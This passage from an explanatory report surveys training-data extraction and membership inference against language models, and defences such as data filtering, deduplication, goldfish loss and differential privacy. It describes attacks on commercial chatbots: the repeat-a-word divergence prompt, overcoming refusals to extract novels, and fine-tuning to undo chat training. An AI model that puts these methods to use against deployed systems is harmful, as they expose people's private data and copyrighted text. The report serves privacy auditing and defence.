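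Neither figure is a general memorisation rate, because the researchers chose texts they knew the chat model had memorised. That choice also makes the result clear, because the test missed more than nine-tenths of these texts on the chat model, even though the model had printed them in answer to a different prompt. Both models had memorised the same texts, although OpenAI had probably fine-tuned them on different data, so the texts almost certainly came from pre-training.

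Only OpenAI could have run the test on the base model behind both, because the company never released that model. An outside red team with access only to the chat model would have struggled to find out what the chat model had memorised.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The researchers first gave ChatGPT short random snippets of text and asked it to continue them, until they had collected 50 million tokens of output. Because OpenAI's training data is secret, they checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text instead. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a 50-token sequence that also appeared in that text, compared with 0.031% for OPT, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters. A red team that stopped there would have reported that ChatGPT leaked less training data than OPT.

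The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it sometimes stopped and produced unrelated text, much as a base model does when it has no prompt. Most was nonsense, but some was training data, including one person's email signature with contact details. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. The later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 examples for the same sum.

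The two versions also differ on personal data. In the first, the researchers examined 15,000 outputs for telephone numbers, postal and email addresses, birthdays and similar details, and checked their findings against the web collection. They confirmed memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. The later version covers only telephone numbers and email addresses, which automated tools found in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs. Both percentages are for text produced by the attack, not ordinary conversations, and the attacker could not choose whose details would appear.

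The researchers began reporting their findings to the affected parties in August 2023. ChatGPT later began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that the terms did not mention repetition and prohibited only automated extraction of data. Nasr and colleagues confirm that this attack no longer works, but add that models can still drift from a task in the same way. Blocking one kind of prompt could not have removed the email signature from the model's parameters.

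The attack failed on GPT-4, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro it recovered text from only 23 training documents at a cost of $113. A red team that relied on this attack alone would have judged GPT-4 resistant to extraction, even though the model readily leaked training data once the researchers fine-tuned it.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They first gave the model the opening words of a book, usually part of its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They went on only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the text they were looking for. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, announced the end of the book or used up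 the budget.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately, but the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before they could begin the second phase.

To score the output, the researchers needed a measure that would tolerate small slips but ignore chance resemblances. They called it near-verbatim recall:

nv-recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of words recovered in long matching blocks, in the right order. The software finds runs of identical words, joins those separated by no more than two words, and drops anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks separated by up to ten words and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words. Suppose a model reproduces one 3,000-word passage of a 50,000-word novel, along with fifty scattered fragments of 30 words each. Its nv-recall is 3,000 / 50,000, or 6%, because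 the 1,500 words in the fragments are not counted.

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Refusals to overcome first | nv-recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

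The researchers also recovered nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. But they tried thirteen books in all, and most runs recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a control they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. They did not get past the first phase with it on any of the models.

The table does not show which model had memorised the most, and Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against using it to rank the models. They chose different settings for each model, partly to avoid its particular filters, and kept the settings that recovered the most text. They generally report a single run for each book. Changing two settings for Gemini greatly changed the result for the same novel. GPT-4.1's score is low mostly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. A more laborious version of the experiment,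 which supplied the first sentence of every chapter, recovered more.

A red team that relied on polite requests would have found the problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have refused and passed the test, even though its parameters contained almost the entire novel. GPT-4.1 would also have passed.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though Ahmed and colleagues do not say their findings were the reason. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

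Anthropic told the press that the technique was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book, according to *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*. It also said that its model learns patterns and does not store copies of specific datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a model that prints nearly a whole novel. The other three companies did not respond. Anthropic is right about the price, since $120 is a lot to pay for an imperfect copy of a children's novel. But the comparison with buying a book does not apply to private details such as Ilse's, which are not sold in bookshops.

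### Fine-tuning interfaces

Some providers let customers fine-tune a commercial model through an API without seeing its parameters. A business might use this to teach a chatbot its house style, but fine-tuning can also undo part of the model's chat training.

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to continue text, using 1,000 short examples taken either from The Pile or from text they had already extracted from ChatGPT. This cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, for which OpenAI gave them special access. They then gave each model 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and counted the replies that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of known web text, excluding anything from the fine-tuning examples.

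| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on The Pile | After fine-tuning on extracted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

A red team testing GPT-3.5 Turbo as sold would have seen about three such replies in 1,000, while a customer who spent $3 could have seen more than 200.

The Llama result doesn't show whether chat training only hides memorised text or also erases some of it. Meta also published the base version of Llama 2, and 9.64% of its replies contained memorised text, far more than for the fine-tuned chat version. Nasr and colleagues suspect that more memorised text remains in the chat version but is hard to reach.

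Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books, so a red team would again have found nothing alarming. After fine-tuning, the longest single run exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to extract passages by more than 30 other authors.

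Their headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure includes any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model might rebuild short phrases without having memorised them. Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT and the four-model experiments, accepts that the long matching runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring back memorised text.

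A revised version of the paper breaks the figure down in a way that largely supports Cooper. When the researchers fine-tuned models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or under 3% of the average book, were in runs of more than 50 words. Some books were exceptions. GPT-4o, for example, produced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs. The revision also adds comparisons with unrelated books, but it lacks the control Cooper most wanted, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

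The study's test of Llama 3.1 405B may be its most informative part, because Meta released both the base and the chat version. On the same measure, the base model scored up to 92% and the chat version between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Short matches inflate all these scores, but the base model also produced a run of 2,680 words, far too long to be a coincidence.

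A provider that sells fine-tuning needs to test the model after fine-tuning as well as before, in line with the Code of Practice's rule on fine-tuning attacks.

### From famous novels to one telephone number

Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, one of the less famous titles, failed in the first phase on all four models. Liu and colleagues also found that coverage rose with a book's popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Popular books are widely quoted and copied online, and models memorise repeated text best. The 95.8% score for *Harry Potter* therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to Ilse.

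A novel is also easier to extract than the number in Ilse's post, because each page the model reproduces becomes part of the prompt for the next, and longer prompts recover more. Ilse's post has only a dozen words of context before the number. The nv-recall measure also discards every match under 100 words, so a chatbot could score zero even if it printed the telephone number of everyone on the forum.

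The experiments on ChatGPT come closer to her situation, since they recovered real people's contact details. But the researchers did not report how many web pages each detail had appeared on. An email signature, for instance, may appear in hundreds of messages in a public archive. Their fine-tuning attack recovered only four telephone numbers or email addresses from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied personal data directly, but only in small open models with up to about 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated text until direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. Fine-tuning the model on its own guesses, with no real addresses supplied, raised the recovery rate by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the rate rose from 42% to 63%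 in a model that had seen the addresses, but the same fine-tuning produced no gain in a matched model that had not. The gain therefore depended on earlier exposure, not just on better guessing.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random strings. This matters for Ilse because, unlike a telephone number, an email address is often based on its owner's name. The effect also weakened sharply after the model was trained specifically to forget the pairs, but ordinary chat training does not have that aim.

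None of these studies measures how often a current commercial chatbot would reveal a private number that appeared once in its training data. A provider could find out more easily than anyone else, because it can pick such records from its own training data and try to recover them from the base model, the chat version and a fine-tuned copy. If the base model produces Ilse's number but the chat version refuses to, her privacy depends on that refusal.

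## Can a test show that a particular record was in the training data?

Extraction recovers a record's contents. In membership inference, the tester already has the record and tries to determine only whether the model was trained on it. A test can do this reliably for an artificial record that someone planted before training. But for an ordinary text such as Ilse Varga's forum post, tests on large language models often do little better than guessing, and outsiders can rarely tell how often the tests are wrong.

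The mere fact that someone's record was in the training data can be sensitive, as in the earlier case of a forum for people with a particular illness. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) uses hospital discharge records as one of its examples, since everyone in that dataset had been in hospital.

### From a loss threshold to reference models

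The simplest attack predicts that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an image classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But for the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its predictions should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

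An attack that uses low loss to identify training records fails because some records are easier to predict than others. Any language model gives "Thank you for your message" a low loss, whether or not it trained on that particular email. A telephone number can keep a high loss even after the model has trained on it once.

Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the record with itself, in models that did and did not train on it. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, has four steps:

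1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that about half of them train on the record.
2. Measure each model's confidence p in the correct answer for the record, and convert it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that did not.
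4. Compute the target model's score and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the scores average 2 for models trained with the record and 0 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 from the target model is then about 55 times as likely if it trained on the record as if it did not (e^(−0.5) / e^(−4.5) ≈ 55). The attacker predicts "member" if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

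### Why false positives matter so much

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish an attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else from a useless attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, the loss threshold found practically no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them.

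The reliability of a positive result also depends on the base rate π, the share of the tested records that were in the training data:

share of positive results that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 5% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and a tester runs it on 100,000 records.

| | 1 in 100 were members | Half were members |
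|---|---|---|
| Members correctly flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
| Non-members wrongly flagged | 99 of 99,000 | 50 of 50,000 |
| Positive results that are right | 34% | 98% |

If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, only about 5% of the positive results in the first column would be correct. A negative result is weak evidence because the attack misses 95% of members. It lowers the chance that a record was a member only slightly, from a base rate of 1% to about 0.95%.

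Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes positive results look more reliable than they would be in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retested LiRA on classifiers trained with standard techniques against overfitting. They set the attack's threshold using only the reference models, since an outsider cannot see how the target model scores its own training data. On CIFAR-10, an average of 91% of positive results were correct when 10% of the records were members, and 67% when 1% were. The records that the attack flagged most confidently also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that a positive result is often weak evidence about an individual, though it may still prompt an attacker to investigate further.

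### Do the attacks work on large language models?

Those classifiers had trained on each picture many times, while language models usually see most of their pre-training text only about once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from The Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They did not try LiRA because it needs many reference models.

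The measure of success was AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that the models had made only about one pass through a very large dataset. Another is that non-members often share text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test articles also appeared in the training data.

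Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many had compared texts from different periods. The WikiMIA dataset, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in these pages, without using a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Looking for dates in the text alone identified 52.3%.

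Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on eight datasets. Even texts written a month apart can differ detectably. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4" as papers from February. An attack that appears to detect membership may therefore only be detecting the text's date.

Two benchmarks from 2026 use better control groups. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that developers shuffle their data before training. It takes a copy of the model saved partway through training, and counts the texts already processed as members and later texts as non-members. Because the order is random, the two groups should not differ systematically, and classifiers given only the texts could not tell them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters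 also had AUCs no better than chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. One of the simplest attacks achieved the best average AUC, 0.68. It was the zlib comparison that researchers had used to find memorised text in GPT-2's output.

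The mean AUC varied widely by type of data. Among the more effective attacks, it was 0.86 for specially prepared maths exercises and 0.59 for everything else, and the number of copies did not explain the difference. When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. A poor control group can therefore make leakage appear smaller or larger than it is.

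### The strong attack at scale

Duan and colleagues reported near-chance results in 2024, either because language models leak little about membership or because the attacks were too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each of their main attacks. They trained each model on a random half of a set of web texts, so the other half was a valid control group.

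LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models made one pass through a dataset of typical size for them. The largest model, with an AUC of 0.553, was less vulnerable than several smaller ones. Repetition mattered more, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This is a particular concern for fine-tuning, because developers often train on a small dataset several times.

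The near-chance results were therefore partly due to weak attacks, but even the strong attack gives poor evidence about individual texts. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Half of the candidates were members, so guessing would have found about 500. If 1% of candidates were members and the error rates stayed the same, about 2.4% of such predictions would be right.

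Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 members. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can evidently carry a statistical trace of a text that it cannot reproduce in practice, so a membership test cannot replace an extraction test. It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models, which are much larger. Training 128 reference copies of one would be prohibitively expensive.

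### Can an outsider prove it?

Suppose Ilse wants to prove to a court that a company trained its chatbot on her post. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a membership attack on an ordinary text cannot provide convincing proof, because nobody can establish its false-positive rate. The court would need to know how often the attack would flag her post if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring this would require retraining the model, probably many times, on data the company keeps secret.

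One reply is to test only texts from just before the model's cutoff date and to use texts from just after it as controls. This reduces the difference in dates, but Zhang and colleagues object that it works for very few texts. The published cutoff may also be wrong, and the company may have collected the website containing the text a year before the cutoff.

Another reply is to compare a published text with its author's unpublished drafts, which the model cannot have seen. However, publication affects what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and almost called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles about him. In the same way, a model might assign Ilse's real number a higher probability because a neighbour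 had quoted it in a reply.

Researchers can also measure an attack's errors on open models whose training data is public. Those measurements do not give the attack's false-positive rate for Ilse's post on a model whose training data is secret.

The objection is convincing when outsiders run the test, but weaker when a provider tests its own model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes internal privacy audits from real-world claims that a model's owner may want to refute. A provider can keep a random sample of its data out of training as a control group. It can then soundly estimate average leakage, but not the false-positive rate for one chosen post.

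Even a correct positive result may not identify the exact record. Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that attacks often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. A company could use this in court to discredit an auditor. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models, where changing a few words of a training text could make the attacks classify it as absent from the training data. Neither error matters much to Ilse, because her number is in the training data whether the crawler copied her post or the neighbour's reply.

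### Canaries

A tester who plants the record can create a valid control group without retraining the model. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls such a record a canary. The tester adds nine random digits to a sentence such as "The random number is" and puts the result in the training data a set number of times. After training, the tester ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gives them in that sentence. The numbers the tester could have chosen but did not are the control group.

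The result is the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
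| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from a proof by Zhang and colleagues. If the tester picks the secret at random and nothing about it reaches the model, the secret is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking k-th or better is at most k divided by the number of possible secrets.

In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first in probability. The second, 281265117, differed by one digit and was only about one-fifteenth as probable.

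Exposure can reveal memorisation that an extraction test would miss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that the ranking detects slight increases in a secret's probability even when the model never prints the secret. A secret that ranks 1,000th is still at risk if an attacker can check guesses, because 1,000 attempts would be enough to find it.

The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so a report needs to state that number. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer-security teams, planted 20 false network identifiers ten times each among 3,000 real records. It compared each identifier with 100 variants, which made the maximum about 6.7 bits. An exposure of 6 bits would be close to the maximum in that study but far below the maximum in the nine-digit test.

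A tester could also rank Ilse's real number against the 10,000 numbers that begin with 555, for a maximum of 13.3 bits. The result would be harder to interpret, because the model might favour some local numbers for other reasons, for example because a shop's number differs from hers by one digit. A canary is chosen at random, so such patterns don't systematically favour it.

### Who can plant a canary?

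A provider can add canaries before training, decide how many copies to include and read the token probabilities afterwards. It can also use canaries to choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues trained two language models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings and found that the models memorised canaries to very different degrees. With one group of settings, nine copies were enough to make a canary extractable. They also describe using the method on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the idea to models that predict people's movements, exposure has since influenced industry audits of models in use.

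A model may memorise a canary made of an odd sentence and a random number more or less easily than an ordinary advertisement, and a test with ten copies of the canary reveals little about the risk to someone whose details appear once. A provider concerned about people like Ilse should plant realistic advertisements with invented names and random numbers, some of them only once, and check that its data-cleaning software did not remove them.

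An outsider usually cannot run this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website owner could hide a random string in a page's code, where a crawler would find it but readers would not. The owner would have to do this before the crawler visited, and would need the model's token probabilities to rank the string. The owner also would not control whether or how often the developer used the page. Ilse cannot use this method for a post that a crawler has already copied.

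A publisher with a lot of text could instead watermark it by slightly favoring certain words, chosen by a secret random key. Zhang and colleagues report that a trained model can reveal the watermark even if only 5% of its training text carried it. But 5% is a very large share of a web-scale dataset, so this evidence is more relevant to fine-tuning.

### What a regulator can conclude

The most direct way to find out whether Ilse's post was in the training data is to search the data. The AI Office can ask a provider for information it needs to check compliance, so it would rarely have to infer from a model's behaviour whether a record was included. Tests are more useful when the data are missing, when the provider's answer is in doubt, or when the question is what the model retained.

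| Method | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the complete training data | The record was there | It was not there in the form searched for |
| Membership attack without reference models | A reason to question the provider | Very little |
| Likelihood-ratio attack with a valid control group | Training left detectable traces; the evidence about one person depends on the error rates and base rate | This attack found no clear traces |
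| Canaries | The model memorised planted secrets of a given type and number of copies | It showed no clear memorisation of those secrets |
| Extraction of a long, unusual text | The text or a copy was in the data, and the model can disclose it | These prompts did not recover it |

A provider that relies on a low AUC to argue that its model is anonymous should also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, because the EDPB's test concerns the risk to each individual. For canaries, the regulator needs the exposure of each one, along with how many copies of it were in the training data and how many secrets were possible. If 20 canaries each appeared once, and 19 have an exposure of about 1 bit while the other has 30 bits, the average is only about 2.5 bits even though the model has memorised one secret completely.

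## Which defences reduce leakage, and what do they leave?

No defence in use today removes the risk of extraction without substantial drawbacks. Developers can clean the data before training, change how the model learns from it, or try to remove or block memorised text afterwards. Each measure works against a particular kind of leak, so testing only for that kind makes the measure seem more effective than it is.

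### Removing personal data

The most direct defence is to delete Ilse Varga's number before the model trains on her post. Software searches the data for patterns such as telephone numbers and email addresses, then deletes or replaces what it finds. The Swiss universities and computing centre behind Apertus, a family of open models, did this for their first version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also applied website owners' opt-outs to pages that crawlers had collected earlier. Acting this early matters most for open models because, as *Apertus* (2025) notes, users can undo later safeguards through further training.

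Apertus 1.5 continued training from the parameters of version 1.0. If a forum opted out between the two versions, the new training data would omit its pages, but the parameters could still hold what version 1.0 had learned from them.

Filters also miss some personal data. Suppose a filter catches 95% of telephone numbers, and Ilse's appears in 40 differently worded posts. If the misses are independent, the filter has only a 13% chance of removing all 40. To test a filter fairly, testers should plant invented numbers in the raw data in many formats and languages, including numbers written out as words, and count how many survive. They should also plant private facts that follow no pattern, such as a diagnosis mentioned in passing.

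### When removal exposes someone else

Removing one person's details can make another person's easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text, deleted from the data every address it printed, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model did not print the deleted addresses, but the same prompts now produced others that had not appeared before. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds.

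Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these controls did. The newly exposed addresses were already close to extraction, since the original model gave them a lower perplexity than the addresses that were never extracted.

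Adding people's addresses to the fine-tuning data has a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on all the addresses output 283 of them, while one fine-tuned on half output 57. Every model was fine-tuned on the same tenth of the addresses, and extraction from that tenth rose more than sevenfold as the researchers added the rest.

Overlapping names seem to explain part of this. In another experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When the researchers removed text with matching names from the later training data, only 10 of the 177 became extractable. The effect may be weaker for Ilse, because a telephone number has less in common with its neighbours than an email address has, but Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses. A provider that deletes records on request should still repeat its extraction test on the people who remain in the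 data, because testing only the deleted records would miss any new leaks among them.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes the extra copies of Ilse's post but leaves one in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a text that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a text that appeared once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), deleting repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, according to the summary in *Merlin* (2026).

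When Carlini and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on deduplicated web text, they found that deduplication helped with sequences that had up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not with those that had more. The software had probably missed some near-copies, which are common. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a tenth of the sequences with 32 exact copies in The Pile also had more than 32 near-copies. *Merlin* cites an estimate that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so 32 near-copies would add about as much as 26 exact copies.

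Deduplication can miss short texts altogether. One method that Carlini and colleagues tested deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Ilse's whole advertisement is shorter than that, so the method would keep every copy surrounded by different text. A fair test therefore searches the cleaned data for the detail itself, here the digits, and reports leakage by the number of times the detail still appears. The test must include details that appear once, because Borkar and colleagues extracted addresses that appeared only once from fine-tuned models. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* warns that deduplication is not enough for bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in the training data.

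### Skipping tokens during training

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave the data alone and change the loss:

goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them from that text. When it later generates the text, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

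The software must skip the same tokens in every copy, or the model will eventually learn them all. It therefore decides whether to skip a token by applying a fixed calculation to the few tokens before it.

In a deliberately extreme experiment, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none when the loss left out one token in four. Benchmark scores hardly changed in their more realistic experiments. Leaving out a quarter of the tokens requires extra training, since the model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

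The protection is much weaker for short secrets. In an example from Hans and colleagues, training skips a third of the tokens, and the model predicts those with a probability of 0.95 and the rest with 0.999. Skipping cuts the chance of reciting 256 tokens from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it cuts the chance only from 98% to 75%. Ilse's number has three tokens. If the software skips one token in four, there is a 42% chance that it skips none of them (0.75³). If it skips only the last, "42", an attacker has a hundred possible endings to try.

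*Apertus* tested the method on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, planting passages from old books up to 128 times in their training data. The models' 500-token continuations of these passages were no closer to the originals than their continuations of passages they had not been trained on. By contrast, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most such passages almost completely after 128 exposures.

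*Apertus* tested 10,672 passages and found 22 failures, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web holds many versions of these works with different line breaks, and a single extra token changes which tokens the software skips. Apertus bases that choice on the preceding 50 tokens, a span longer than Ilse's advertisement, so the choice would depend partly on the text before the advertisement. Copies on different pages would therefore have different gaps, and the model could learn every digit.

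A fair test of this defence uses short secrets and slightly different copies, and tries several candidates for each gap. Short secrets need their own test because a leaked telephone number would barely change a similarity score averaged over 500 tokens. The test should also cover membership inference, because the zlib comparison still identified more than 60% of the repeated training articles in Hans and colleagues' models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

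### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε (epsilon) means that the model would have turned out much the same without the record. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually make it smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. A procedure that published one of *n* records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, so a larger δ could permit a serious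 leak.

The usual method changes the training cycle by limiting each example's influence and adding noise. For each example in a batch, the software computes the gradient, which is the list of parameter changes that would reduce the loss on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the software shortens it to the limit, which is called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters. The model still learns ordinary grammar because thousands of examples push it that way and together outweigh the noise, but the noise largely hides the one example that pushes it towards Ilse's digits.

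The definition covers any set of results, including all the models for which an attacker would answer "this record was in the training data". It therefore limits every membership attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of the members, because e² is about 7.4. The limit also applies to extraction. If an attacker could guess Ilse's number one time in 10,000 from a model trained without her post, training on the post can raise the attacker's chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000. The limit still holds if the attacker fine-tunes the model or invents a better attack, unless the attacker adds the record from another source.

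The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the formula permits, but the evidence of safety then comes from testing rather than the guarantee.

### VaultGemma

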